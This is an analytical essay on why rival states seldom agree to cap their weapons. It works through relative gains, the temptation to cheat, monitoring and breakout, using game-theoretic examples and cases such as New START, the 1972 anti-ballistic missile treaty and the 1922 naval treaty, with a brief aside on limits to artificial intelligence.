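# Relative gains, verification costs and distrust as limits on agreements between rival states

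## What rival states agree to, and why the pattern needs explaining

Rival states often agree to talk, to warn each other of military activity and to exchange information, but they agree much less often to limit what they build. Political scientists trace the difference to four obstacles: unequal gains, the temptation to cheat, doubt about the other side's aims, and the risk that inspectors will learn secrets. Most of the evidence concerns warships, missiles and nuclear warheads, but governments that wanted to limit artificial intelligence would face the same obstacles.

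### The puzzle of costly arming

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, start from the cost of weapons. A state arms to do better in a war, or to bargain for more because its rival can see that it would do better in one. But the two sides could save the money they would spend on weapons by negotiating the result that arming would have brought them.

Suppose two states share something worth 100 and each now holds half. If each spends 10 on new weapons, and one state's better arms industry shifts the division to 60 and 40, they end up with 50 and 30 after costs. Settling at 60 and 40 without the new weapons would leave each of them 10 better off. Both would do better than in the arms race under any division that gives the stronger state more than 50 and the weaker one more than 30. Their failure to agree on such a division needs explaining.

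Scholars have long asked the same question about war, which also destroys value that a settlement could have saved. Coe and Vaynman find arming more puzzling than war, because wars are rare and arming goes on everywhere. Citing the CIA World Factbook, they put world military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2% of world output. SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks military budgets, counted $2.887 trillion for 2025, or 2.5% of world output, after eleven yearly rises in a row. The two totals come from different compilers, so the difference between them means little, but SIPRI's own series rose by 41% in real terms between 2016 and 2025. The United States and China accounted for about 45% of the 2025 total.

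These totals overstate what agreements could save. States would keep some forces whatever their rivals did, and Coe and Vaynman concede that part of the money returns to the civilian economy. Still, they estimate that half the 2016 sum would have been enough to end world poverty and raise world research spending by half, with money left over for bed nets and HIV treatment. Even if agreements could save only a modest fraction of that, rival states forgo a lot by not reaching them.

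### Anarchy and arms control

A state that breaks a treaty usually faces only other states, whereas a company that breaks a contract can end up in court. International relations scholars use the word anarchy for this lack of an authority above states that could enforce their promises to one another. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, lists anarchy as the first of five assumptions behind realism, the school of thought that sees world politics as a competition for power and security. He adds that the word does not mean chaos and that states frequently cooperate under anarchy. International organisations do not end anarchy, because states choose whether to obey the rules they have written. Mearsheimer (2026), in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, still treats competition between great powers as endemic to the modern system of states.

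Anarchy underlies all four obstacles, but it cannot explain the pattern by itself. It is present in every year and for every kind of agreement, yet states have signed some agreements and refused others.

The usual definition of arms control comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. As quoted in Egel and Vaynman's *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (2021), it covers "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that aim to make war less likely, to limit its scope and violence if it comes, or to reduce the cost of being ready for it. The definition assumes that enemies share some interests. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from the early years of the field, uses game theory to make the same point. It describes military preparations, and even war, as not zero-sum, meaning that one side's loss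 need not equal the other's gain.

On this view, an arms control agreement need not reduce the number of weapons. Henry Kissinger, writing at about the same time, wanted both superpowers to build nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, so that neither would gain much by striking first. Robert Bowie defined arms control more narrowly, including only agreements to regulate some aspect of military capability or potential. Michael Krepon compared these definitions in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) and remarked that Schelling and Halperin's had displaced the others.

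How rare arms control looks depends on how it is defined. Egel and Vaynman use the wide definition and find a robust, long-standing tool of foreign policy. Coe and Vaynman count agreed limits on arming and find them exceedingly rare. The two articles, both co-written by Jane Vaynman, are consistent. Rivals cooperate on military matters quite often, but little of that cooperation restricts what they build, and this pattern needs explaining.

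### Three kinds of agreement

It helps to sort agreements by what they ask of a state.

A capability limit is an agreed ceiling or ban on what a state may build, test, hold or train. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads. It expired in February 2026, which left the two countries with no cap on their arsenals, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026).

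A transparency measure obliges a state to give information but does not limit its forces. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for instance, members allow one another to fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory. According to Egel and Vaynman, these flights provided information critical to the American response to Russia's actions in Ukraine in 2014. The United States has since left the treaty.

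A communication measure sets up a channel for messages, such as the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed on in June 1963.

A single treaty can contain more than one kind of commitment. As well as setting a ceiling, New START required the two countries to notify each other when they moved a nuclear weapon, and they exchanged more than 25,000 notices in 15 years. Inspectors from each side also visited the other's missile, bomber and submarine bases. The notices and visits helped each side check that the other was keeping to the ceiling. In a treaty without a ceiling, the same notices would be a transparency measure.

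Events since New START lapsed fit the pattern. On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen, declared that nuclear war must never be fought and pledged to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said that the statement set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply. The three leaders could agree straight away to talk, though one declaration is weak evidence and the promised dialogue may yet lead to talks about limits.

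Egel and Vaynman give reasons to doubt that bad relations explain this pattern. The United States and the Soviet Union reached an agreement in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in 1972, during a thaw, but they negotiated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned a whole class of missiles, when relations were tense. Arms control is by definition between potential enemies. Hostility may make it harder, but some hostile states have managed it, so an explanation has to look at the choices each side faces when a limit is proposed.

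### The prisoner's dilemma

The simplest model of those choices is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Two states each decide once whether to arm or hold back, before seeing the other's choice. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better. In each cell, the first number is the state's and the second is its rival's.

| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
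| State arms | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival holds back, the state gets 3 by holding back too and 5 by arming. If the rival arms, the state gets 0 by holding back and 1 by arming. The state therefore does better by arming whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same payoffs and reasons in the same way, so both arm and get 1, although both would have preferred the 3 they could have had by holding back.

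Even if the two states had promised each other beforehand to hold back, both would still arm, because a promise alone doesn't change the payoffs in the table. A court that could fine any state that arms would change them. With a fine of *f* points, holding back is better against a restrained rival if 3 > 5 − *f*, so *f* must be more than 2, and better against an armed rival if 0 > 1 − *f*, so *f* must be more than 1. Any fine above 2 would therefore keep both states from arming, but under anarchy nobody can collect it.

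Coe and Vaynman argue that the fear of a rival cheating in secret, on which many theories of arming rest, is real but cannot alone explain why limits are rare. The lone cheater gets 5 only because the victim finds out too late. But arming, unlike a government's resolve, is not inherently hard to see, and a state can prove that it is complying by giving the other side enough access to its territory. If the other side would notice a violation immediately and arm in response, cheating no longer yields 5. The choice is then between 3 for both and 1 for both, and neither state needs to trust the other.

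I think this objection succeeds against the simple version of the story, in which secrecy is just a fact of life.

Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals are reluctant to let each other inspect because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal how to attack the state that allows them.

### Four obstacles, taken one at a time

The table also assumes that both states gain equally from restraint, that each knows the other's payoffs, and that verification plays no part. Dropping these assumptions shows the remaining obstacles to agreement.

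One side may refuse a limit because the other would gain more from it, even though both would gain. A state may break a limit because it gains more by arming while its rival complies than by complying too. A state may arm because it cannot tell whether its rival wants safety or conquest. A state that intends to comply may still refuse the checks because they would expose other things it wants to keep secret.

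Real disputes mix these obstacles together. When New START lapsed, Trump called it a badly negotiated deal that was "being grossly violated", objecting both to America's share and to cheating. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, a *World Politics* article, likewise traces arms races to different patterns of preferences, complicated by sources of uncertainty such as poor intelligence and deliberate misrepresentation. An invented case makes it possible to examine each obstacle separately.

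Arland and Besk are hypothetical neighbouring states. Each wants all of the fishing ground between them, and each knows that the other does too. They are considering a ban on a new coastal missile. If both build the missile, each gets a payoff of 1, and if both keep to the ban, each gets 3. Satellites can spot any launch site at once, and either state could respond to a violation immediately. The satellite pictures also reveal nothing that either state wants to hide, so nothing prevents an agreement and they sign the ban.

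If the ban is instead worth 4 to Arland and 2 to Besk, because Arland's missile would have cost more, both still do better than 1. Neither could get away with cheating, and each knows what the other wants. But Arland will spend its larger saving on patrol boats for the fishing ground, so Besk may prefer both states getting 1 to getting 2 while Arland gets 4.

Suppose the shares are equal again, at 3 each, and the missile is small enough to hide in a barn. A state that builds alone now gets 5 and its neighbour gets 0, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Both states' aims are plain and inspectors would expose no secrets, but neither inspectors nor satellites would find the missiles. Coe and Vaynman would regard this case as unusual, because they hold that inspectors with unlimited access could detect cheating with certainty.

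Suppose the barn remains, but the missile is so expensive that building it alone brings a state only 2. Neither state now has a reason to cheat, because each prefers the 3 it gets from the ban. But Arland cannot see Besk's payoffs. Besk's leaders might want the coast as well as the fish, in which case a lone missile would be worth 5 to them. Arland may build its own missile rather than risk being left with 0, and the ban then fails even though both states would have honoured it.

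In the last case, both states know that building alone brings either of them only 2, which removes both temptation and doubt. But Arland's constitution forbids it to sign any arms treaty without mutual inspections on the ground. Inspectors would discover gaps in the radar cover on both coasts, and each state would lose 3 points from this exposure. The ban would then leave each state with 0, less than the 1 it gets if both build, so there is still no deal even though the shares are equal.

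The constitutional rule is contrived. Governments normally ask for inspectors because they suspect cheating or doubt the other side's aims, so the harm from being inspected is rarely the only obstacle to agreement. Distinguishing the obstacles still matters to anyone drafting a treaty, because they have different remedies. Arland could even out the unequal ban by paying Besk 1 point, but that wouldn't help inspectors find a missile hidden in a barn. More intrusive inspections might, but Besk could not safely accept them in the case of the radar gaps.

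## Relative gains: when the other side's larger share blocks an agreement

In the fishing-ground example, Besk had reason to refuse a missile ban that would have doubled its payoff, because the ban would have quadrupled Arland's. Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) gave realism its modern form, thought that insecure states generally reason this way. They ask who will gain more before they cooperate, since a state with the larger share may use it to damage the other.

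Joseph Grieco developed this idea into a longer argument against scholars such as Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, who accepted that states live under anarchy but were more hopeful about cooperation. They analysed world politics as a prisoner's dilemma, assumed that each state cares only about its own payoff, and concluded that the main obstacle was cheating. They thought international institutions could reduce cheating by bringing the same states together repeatedly and organising penalties. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco (1988) replied that they had misunderstood realism. He argued that even if an institution stopped all cheating, a state would still worry about an honest partner growing stronger under the agreement.

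### Grieco's formula

Grieco wrote a state's utility, meaning the value it places on an outcome, as

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own gain, W is its rival's, and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. If k is 0, the state cares only about its absolute gain, as Axelrod and Keohane assumed. If k is 1, each unit by which the rival's gain exceeds the state's cancels one unit of the state's own gain. Grieco thought that k stays above 0 even between allies, though it is lower than between enemies. According to the Open University's *China and the USA*, many realists expect relative gains to matter most in dealings with a powerful and antagonistic rival.

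Suppose that A and B each get 1 without a deal, and that a deal would give A 3 and B 5. If k is the weight A puts on B's lead of 2, A values the deal at 3 − 2k and no deal at 1, so it accepts only if k is at most 1. B would get the larger share, so it accepts at any k.

If B hands over one unit, both get 4, so the gap disappears and A accepts at any k. B also accepts, because 4 is better than 1. B can often hand over less. If it hands over *t* units, A's utility is 3 + *t* − k(2 − 2*t*), which reaches 1 when *t* = (2k − 2)/(2k + 1).

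| A's sensitivity, k | A's utility from the deal without payment | Smallest payment that wins A over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | none |
| 1 | 1 | none |
| 2 | −1 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −5 | 0.67 |
| 10 | −17 | 0.86 |

However sensitive A is, it never needs more than one unit, because one unit makes the shares equal.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, pointed out that Grieco's formula does not match his own description of it. Grieco wrote that a state will stay out of an arrangement if it expects its partners to gain more. The formula makes a milder claim, which is easier to believe. If k is 0.7, a state that would gain 25 while its partner gained 60 has a utility of 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5. This is above zero, so the state joins even though its partner gains more than twice as much.

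Lieshout also objected that Grieco had left out what happens if there is no agreement. A state facing destruction will join an alliance even if its ally benefits more. The example above allows for this by comparing the deal with no deal, and for arms limits this comparison can change whether a state accepts. Suppose that without a limit B would pull ahead, leaving A with 1 and B with 4, while the limit still gives A 3 and B 5. The limit then gains A 2 and B only 1, so the gap narrows from 3 to 2 and A accepts at any k.

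Now B may refuse. B values the limit at 5 + 2k and no limit at 4 + 3k, so it accepts only if k is at most 1. A state that expects to fall further behind without a limit can welcome one that still leaves it behind, while the leader may object because the limit would shrink its lead, even though it would stay ahead.

### Evidence from trade

In *Cooperation among Nations* (1990), Grieco tested his argument on the codes that governments negotiated in the Tokyo Round of trade talks in the 1970s. The codes dealt with trade barriers other than tariffs, such as rules that favour domestic firms in government purchasing. He examined how the United States and the European Community complied with the codes, settled disputes and wrote further rules between 1980 and 1987. He concluded that realism explained the record better than its rival, because governments held back from arrangements that promised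 gains to everyone when they feared that their partners would gain more.

Most of these governments were military allies, so if concern about relative gains affected them, it should affect hostile states more. But a government that only wanted to protect its own manufacturers would also have resisted opening its markets to stronger foreign competitors, whether or not it feared their countries. The two motives are hard to separate in the trade codes, so the codes are weak evidence about how governments negotiate over weapons.

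Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, doubted that such fears would obstruct trade after the Cold War. With several major powers and shifting alliances, a state could not be confident that cutting trade with one partner would make it safer. The relative gains from trade were also likely to be low between the countries that threatened each other most, and economic conflict could turn a potential threat into a real one. Much of this reasoning depends on there being several major powers, so it is far less reassuring for two dominant rivals.

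### Compensation and fixed ratios

In trade, governments do pay each other to even out a bargain. The United States agreed to pay Brazil $147 million a year to keep American cotton subsidies in place after the World Trade Organization ruled against them.

A laboratory experiment, *Side-Payments and the Cost of Conflict*, gives some idea of how such payments work between opponents. Before a costly contest, one player could offer the other a payment to avoid it. In theory, responders should accept binding offers even when the settlement strongly favours the proposer, and proposers who can break their word should offer nothing. Binding payments reduced conflict, and 87% of the resulting efficiency gains came from avoided contests. But responders rejected 30% of the binding offers, and proposers offered more equal shares than the theory predicted. Non-binding offers also helped, but less.

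The rejections seem consistent with Grieco's claim, but they do not test it directly. A player may reject a small share because it seems unfair, or because he thinks he has a good chance of winning the contest, without considering what the proposer might do with the money later.

Rival states also lack a way to make their offers binding. Ethan Kapstein, whose research appears in Princeton SPIA's *When Do Side Payments Between Countries Generate Positive Results*, found that states discount promised payments for this reason. Both sides are more likely to keep to the terms of a payment that imposes a smaller political or economic burden.

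Paying a rival to give up weapons usually has drawbacks for the payer. A can spend the money on other weapons, so B would be helping to finance a hostile army and would have to defend that at home. Timing is also a problem. If A scraps its missiles first and B pays in yearly instalments, B can stop paying once the missiles are gone. If B pays everything in advance, A can keep both the money and the missiles. Compensation is more practical when B can hand over something of military value in small steps, each matched by a step from A.

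A fixed ratio sets each side's share within the limit itself, so no separate payment is needed. In the naval treaty of 1922, the United States and Britain held Japan to six units of naval strength for every ten of their own. In exchange, the United States promised not to fortify bases in the Western Pacific, which Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, regards as a substantial Japanese advantage in Northeast Asia. The promise compensated Japan without yearly payments.

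Suppose two countries would build 100 and 60 ships without an agreement. If they agreed to a ratio of ten to six, they could build 50 and 30 instead. Both would save a great deal of money, and the larger fleet would still be five-thirds the size of the smaller.

Grieco's formula, however, uses differences, and the difference has fallen from 40 ships to 20. Whether the weaker side has gained therefore depends on whether the 20-ship lead matters more than the five-to-three ratio, and admirals on the two sides may disagree. A ratio also works only if both sides accept that one ship, launcher or warhead is roughly equivalent to another. An equal ceiling, like New START's, is a ratio of one to one. Negotiators don't have to argue over who deserves more, but the side that is ahead has to give up its lead.

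### Two states or many

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, used formal models to work out when concern about relative gains should matter. He found that it impedes cooperation between two states and helps justify treating anarchy as a prisoner's dilemma, but that it matters much less if the states' absolute gains do not already form a prisoner's dilemma.

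Arland and Besk's expensive missile illustrates both points. Each state got 3 if both kept to the ban, and a state that built alone got 2 while its neighbour got 0, so neither wanted to cheat. If Arland also cares about the gap between its payoff and Besk's, with sensitivity k, building alone is worth 2 + 2k to it. As long as k is below 0.5, Arland still prefers to keep the ban. Above 0.5, it would rather build alone. If Besk's sensitivity is also above 0.5, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma that their absolute gains alone did not create.

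Snidal argued that the concern weakens further when more than two states compete. Suppose that A cares only about its position, measured as its own gain minus the average gain of all the other states. A deal with B gives A 2 and B 4, and any other states gain nothing. With only two states, A's position worsens by 2 and it refuses. With a third state, the average gain of the others is 2, and A's position is unchanged. With a fourth, the average falls to 1.33 and A's position improves by 0.67, because A and B have both gained relative to the other two states. In general, A accepts if its own gain exceeds B's gain divided by the number of other states.

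Grieco also expected states to prefer agreements with more members, since gaps in gains are then more likely to even out. His opponents preferred fewer members, because a small group finds it easier to negotiate and to catch cheating. A treaty drafter may have to trade some of one advantage for the other.

The averaging in this example assumes that A fears every state equally. If A fears only B, it will still compare itself with B, however many other states there are. The Cold War superpowers were close to this case. Many countries had armies, but neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would have accepted nuclear inferiority to the other in return for gains over a third country. Snidal allowed that relative gains may affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states are much more important than the rest.

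### When a larger share becomes dangerous

Grieco treated concern for relative gains as part of a state's preferences. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced it to the constraints a state faces. In his model, states care only about their own payoffs. They worry about a rival's larger gain when the rival could use it to attack without heavy losses, and stop worrying when the losses from using force would be too great.

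The example of A and B can show the reasoning with k set to 0. Suppose each side also holds half of a territory worth 20, and either can fight for all of it after the deal. The winner takes the territory, and each side loses *c* from the fighting. The two are equally strong without the deal, but B's extra 2 units from it raise B's chance of winning to 70%.

After the deal, B can expect 14 − *c* from attacking and 10 from not attacking, so it attacks if *c* is below 4. If war costs 5, B does not attack, and A ends up with 13, made up of 3 from the deal and 10 in territory. A would have had 11 without the deal, so it signs. If war costs only 1, B attacks and A can expect 6 − 1 = 5 from the war. Its total is then 8, so it refuses the deal. A could offer B 3 units of territory not to attack, but that would leave A with 10, still less than 11. A's preferences are the same in both cases, and only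 the cost of war differs.

This is a better account than a fixed k because it explains why k should be high in one relationship and low in another. The political scientist Steven Miller draws out the implication in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*. Economists assume that a firm maximises profit whether it has many competitors or none, and they explain differences in its behaviour by differences in its market. Miller thinks scholars who debated whether states "want" absolute or relative gains were arguing over an assumption when they should have been explaining an outcome.

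Miller goes further and claims that all gains worth fighting over are relative, because when two sides divide a good, more for one means less for the other. This is true of the territory in the example or of a fishing ground, but two states that save money by not building missiles can both keep their savings. An arms limit usually involves both kinds of good, and the savings become a problem when one side can use them to take more of the territory.

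Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, derives a related "war constraint": states can limit military competition only as far as each still prefers peace to attacking. Arms bought to deter an attack make peace more expensive for the buyer, and so make war relatively more attractive to it. Its rival must then arm more heavily to deter it. In the example, a limit that gave B a 70% chance of victory would break the constraint whenever war cost less than 4.

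A gain matters more if it leads to further gains. In Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996), two states bargain over territory in successive periods, and the division in one period determines their military odds in the next. If land added to military strength in the example too, the 3 units that A gave up to avoid war would raise B's odds again, and B could demand more. John Matthews argued in *Current Gains and Future Outcomes* (1996) that states worry most about relative gains that accumulate this way.

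A lead of 2 that doubles each round becomes 32 after four rounds, while the same lead halving each round falls to 0.125. If A can see that B's lead will double each round, it has reason to reject a gap it would otherwise ignore. A lead in AI might compound like this if AI systems sped up the research that produces their successors. Compensation is also much smaller if made early, since B can equalise the shares by transferring 1 unit to A at the start but would need to transfer 16 after four rounds.

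In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) debated these models. Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it. Snidal answered with a further proof that concern about relative gains weakens as the number of states grows, even without those assumptions. Grieco found Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other important reasons why states are sensitive to relative gains. Powell replied by discussing what scholars can learn from different assumptions about preferences and constraints.

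Snidal agreed that concern about relative gains is serious between two states, so the dispute with him matters less for arms limits between two superpowers. Grieco's objection to Powell is more troublesome, because if states worry about gaps in gains for reasons unrelated to how much they would lose by using force, making war unprofitable will not be enough to reassure them.

### Limits as a way to get ahead

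States also propose arms limits to gain an advantage over their rivals. Maurer names advantage as one of three purposes of arms control, alongside disarmament and stability. Defenders of seeking advantage argue that some states are more warlike than others, so an agreement that favours the peaceful ones strengthens deterrence, but any government can consider itself peaceful.

His main case is the 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles, the interceptors meant to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told President Nixon in 1969 that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best." Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, expected American electronics and computing to produce a much better system than the Soviet Union could build, and at first they wanted to keep all twelve planned sites.

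Congress was less keen. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on the first phase, and only the vice president's vote saved it. Laird and Packard now saw a strict limit as useful, because it would limit the Soviets to as few sites as Congress was willing to fund. In April 1970 the American delegation proposed one or two bases for each side, and the Soviets accepted the principle immediately.

The two men then came to believe that Congress would pay for four sites. In 1971 the Defense Department insisted on four American bases to one Soviet base, and after months of wrangling the American negotiators lowered their demand to two to one. The Soviets held out for equal numbers. Nixon and Kissinger concluded that Moscow would accept nothing else, and the treaty gave each side two bases. The parties later reduced this to one each.

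The search for an advantage continued despite equal numbers. The treaty restricted testing and deployment but not research that stopped short of testing, and American officials insisted on a clause that let either side withdraw. Laird's camp could therefore regard it as a way to hold the Soviets back until American technology and the mood in Congress improved. Their opponents in the State Department supported the treaty because they thought missile defences were dangerous and wanted to restrict them permanently.

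Maurer's account shows how two states that both care about relative gains can still sign an agreement if each expects to gain more than the other. Suppose A believes that it will get 5 and B will get 3, while B believes that it will get 5 and A will get 3. Each values the deal at 5 + 2k, where k is the weight it puts on the gap, so caring more about the gap makes the deal more attractive to both. If each instead expects to get 3 while the other gets 5, and k is above 1.5, both refuse the deal even though each expects to gain from it. Maurer's evidence comes mostly from the American side, and he describes what scholars know of Soviet motives as limited and mixed, so the Soviets may not have shared the American optimism in 1972.

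### When the concern should block a capability limit

A rival's larger share can block a limit only if the rival gains more than it would have without the limit and can turn the difference into force or credible threats. If it cannot, Powell's reasoning gives the other side no cause to refuse. The concern should be strongest between two states that mainly fear each other and are close enough in strength for a modest gain to matter. Lieshout argues that large differences in capability make states less sensitive to gaps in gains, and a small country does have little reason to reject a profitable deal just because it would make a much stronger state slightly stronger.

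Even then, negotiators may be able to repair the deal by setting a ratio or making a concession on another issue. They will struggle if the capability cannot be counted in comparable units, or if the advantage will grow faster than they can renegotiate the terms.

Nuclear weapons are a test of this reasoning, because nuclear war would be so destructive that a small numerical lead should be nearly useless. Yet the Defense Department spent about a year pressing for the United States to have more bases than the Soviets. Officials may have wanted an edge for bargaining. Kissinger wanted one to strengthen a president's resolve in a crisis, though scholars still disagree about whether small nuclear advantages have that effect. Or Grieco may have been right that some officials dislike falling behind even when it would do them little harm. Either way, the dispute delayed the treaty but did not prevent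 it, because equal ceilings were available and Congress was unlikely to fund a much larger American system.

A leading state whose legislature would readily have funded the next stage would have given up more by accepting the same ceiling. It would also have had a stronger reason to refuse if it expected its lead to keep growing.

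## The temptation to cheat, and why agreements that are kept often ask little

Even after two states have agreed how to divide the gains, either may do better by breaking the agreement. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a state gets 5 if it arms while its rival holds back but only 3 if both hold back, so both arm and each ends up with 1. Real rivals, however, deal with each other repeatedly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for more than forty years, and each can change its policy in response to what the other has just done.

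### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Axelrod and Keohane based their hopes for cooperation on repeated interaction. As Fearon (1998) summarises the argument in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, a state will not cheat today if it cares enough about later payoffs and expects its rival to retaliate. Scholars call the weight of these later payoffs the shadow of the future. Tit-for-tat, the best-known retaliatory strategy, begins with cooperation and then copies the other side's last move. Each superpower could leave the other's spy satellites alone, for example, because shooting one down would have put its own at risk.

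Suppose the two states play the game every year, and each values a payoff next year at 0.9 of the same payoff now, a fraction called the discount factor. If both hold back forever, each gets 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, which adds up to 30. Suppose also that once either state catches the other cheating, both arm forever, which game theorists call the grim trigger. From then on each gets 1 a year, which adds up to 10 when discounted the same way.

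A state that cheats gains 2 this year. If its rival catches it, it loses 2 in every later year, and those losses are worth 2 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 18 today. If the chance of detection each year is *p*, cheating pays only if

2 > 18*p*

which means that *p* must be below one in nine, or about 11%. The threshold is the same whether the state cheats once or keeps cheating until its rival catches it. A persistent cheater can expect 37.6 if the chance of detection is 5%, but only 22.3 if it is 25%.

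Monitors who would miss a violation in seven years out of eight could therefore still deter it if both states are patient. With a discount factor of 0.5, even certain detection would only make cheating break even, while with a factor of 0.99, a detection chance of about 1% would be enough. The model assumes that the victim cannot tell from its own payoffs that its rival has cheated, which is reasonable for weapons that nobody has yet used. In the model, Keohane's institutions can help by collecting information, which raises the chance of detection.

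Fearon treats monitoring as a matter of delay. In his model the benefits of an agreement add up to 1 a year, and a state with share *z* gets *a* a year if it cheats, until its rival detects the cheating and responds after a time Δ. Both then stop cooperating for good, which costs the state *c* a year. With a discount rate of *r*, the state complies as long as

*r*Δ ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*)/(*a* − *z*)]

If *a* is 2, *c* is 1 and *r* is 10% a year, a state with half the benefits complies if its rival needs no more than 6.9 years to catch it cheating and respond. A state with 30% of the benefits complies only if the delay is 5.7 years or less. The state with the smaller share has less to lose from a breakdown, so an unequal agreement needs faster monitoring.

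### Breakout

The threat to arm later deters cheating only if the cheater will still be vulnerable then. In a breakout, a state leaves or violates a limit fast enough to gain an advantage before the other side can respond.

Suppose that a state that cheats undetected for three years gains so large a lead that it gets 5 in every later year, whatever its rival does. The chance of detection is 20% a year. If cheating could not produce such a lead, it would be worth 24.3 and complying would be worth 30, so the state would comply. With the lead possible, the state has a 51% chance of going undetected for all three years, and cheating is worth 33.9. To deter it, monitors would need about a 26% chance of detection a year, compared with 11% if no such lead were possible. If a single undetected year were enough to gain the lead, they would need 56%.

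Even certain detection would not deter a violation if it came only after the violator had secured its lead. In Fearon's example from civil wars, a faction that takes control of the state by breaking a power-sharing deal can destroy its opponents or weaken them permanently, so they cannot retaliate.

Hiding a few warheads matters much less when both states have thousands. Under New START's ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads, a state that hid 50 more would have added about 3% to its force. Under a ceiling of 100, the same 50 would add 50%, and under a complete ban they would give it a monopoly. Deeper cuts therefore make a small amount of cheating more valuable, even though 50 warheads may be no easier for monitors to find.

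### Iklé's question

The grim trigger assumes that the victim always responds. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought governments had concentrated on detecting violations and neglected how to respond to them. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection would not deter a state unless it expected the consequences to outweigh its gains. He made the argument famous in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?"

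Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, describes Iklé's two kinds of military response to a violation. Restorative measures return both sides to the military situation they would have been in without the agreement. Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than that, for instance when the injured state begins a larger build-up. Iklé expected restorative measures to deter little, since a cheater might reason "heads you lose, tails we're even."

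In the repeated game, though, the grim trigger is purely restorative and still deters cheating, because both states go back to getting 1 a year and the cheater had been getting 3. Iklé's pessimism is justified when the agreement is worth little to the cheater. If mutual restraint gave it only 1.2 a year, it would gain 3.8 by cheating once and lose 1.8 from the permanent return to 1, so it would cheat even if detection were certain.

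Duration matters as well. Suppose the states go back to cooperating after a fixed number of years.

| Years of mutual arming after detection | Yearly chance of detection needed to deter cheating |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | even certainty is not enough |
| 2 | 58% |
| 5 | 27% |
| 10 | 17% |
| forever | 11% |

The victim also gets 1 instead of 3 while the punishment lasts, so it has a reason to end the punishment early. If the cheater expects to be forgiven after a year, the threat of punishment won't deter it from cheating.

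Iklé gave political reasons to expect this. An injured government might not want to punish a past violation if doing so would endanger other policies that seemed more promising. He thought world opinion would be ineffective because people forget quickly. Deterrence would require voters to accept higher military spending and a greater risk of an arms race, and a potential violator would have to believe they would.

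Treaties with many members have another weakness, which is that states have little reason to act against violations that do not threaten them. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, while East Asian members showed little interest in Iraq's. Roberts does find more machinery for responding than Iklé expected, including specialised commissions and a larger role for the UN Security Council, but it still depends on a few governments willing to use it.

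### The depth of agreements

Many scholars of international law report that states generally comply with their treaties, even though cheating is tempting and punishment is unreliable. They also report that enforcement has had little to do with this compliance.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept the finding that states usually keep their agreements but dispute the conclusions drawn from it. They imagine a school board member who cuts music funding and then counts the wrong notes at concerts. She hears no more mistakes than in a district that kept its funding, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect the parties to break.

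Downs and colleagues compare treaties by depth, meaning how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They give the example of two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty and have a discount factor of 0.95. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from complying. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19%.

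Much of the Cold War record fits their argument. The interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of intercontinental missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. SALT II, signed in 1979, cut launchers and bombers but allowed each side 40% more intercontinental missiles with multiple warheads by 1985. Total nuclear weapons, including the cruise missiles allowed on bombers, could rise by 50–70%. Both governments could comply while carrying out most of their existing plans.

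The naval treaty of 1922 was more ambitious, and its members broke it more often. The United States converted two battlecruisers into aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons, although the limit for such conversions was 33,000. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20%. Downs and colleagues also mention the battleship *Yamato*, which was almost twice as heavy as Japan announced, but Japan began building it in 1937, after the treaty had expired. Robert Kaufman, the historian they rely on, writes that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. He adds that domestic politics prevented an effective response to those officials knew about or suspected, which is the failure Iklé warned of.

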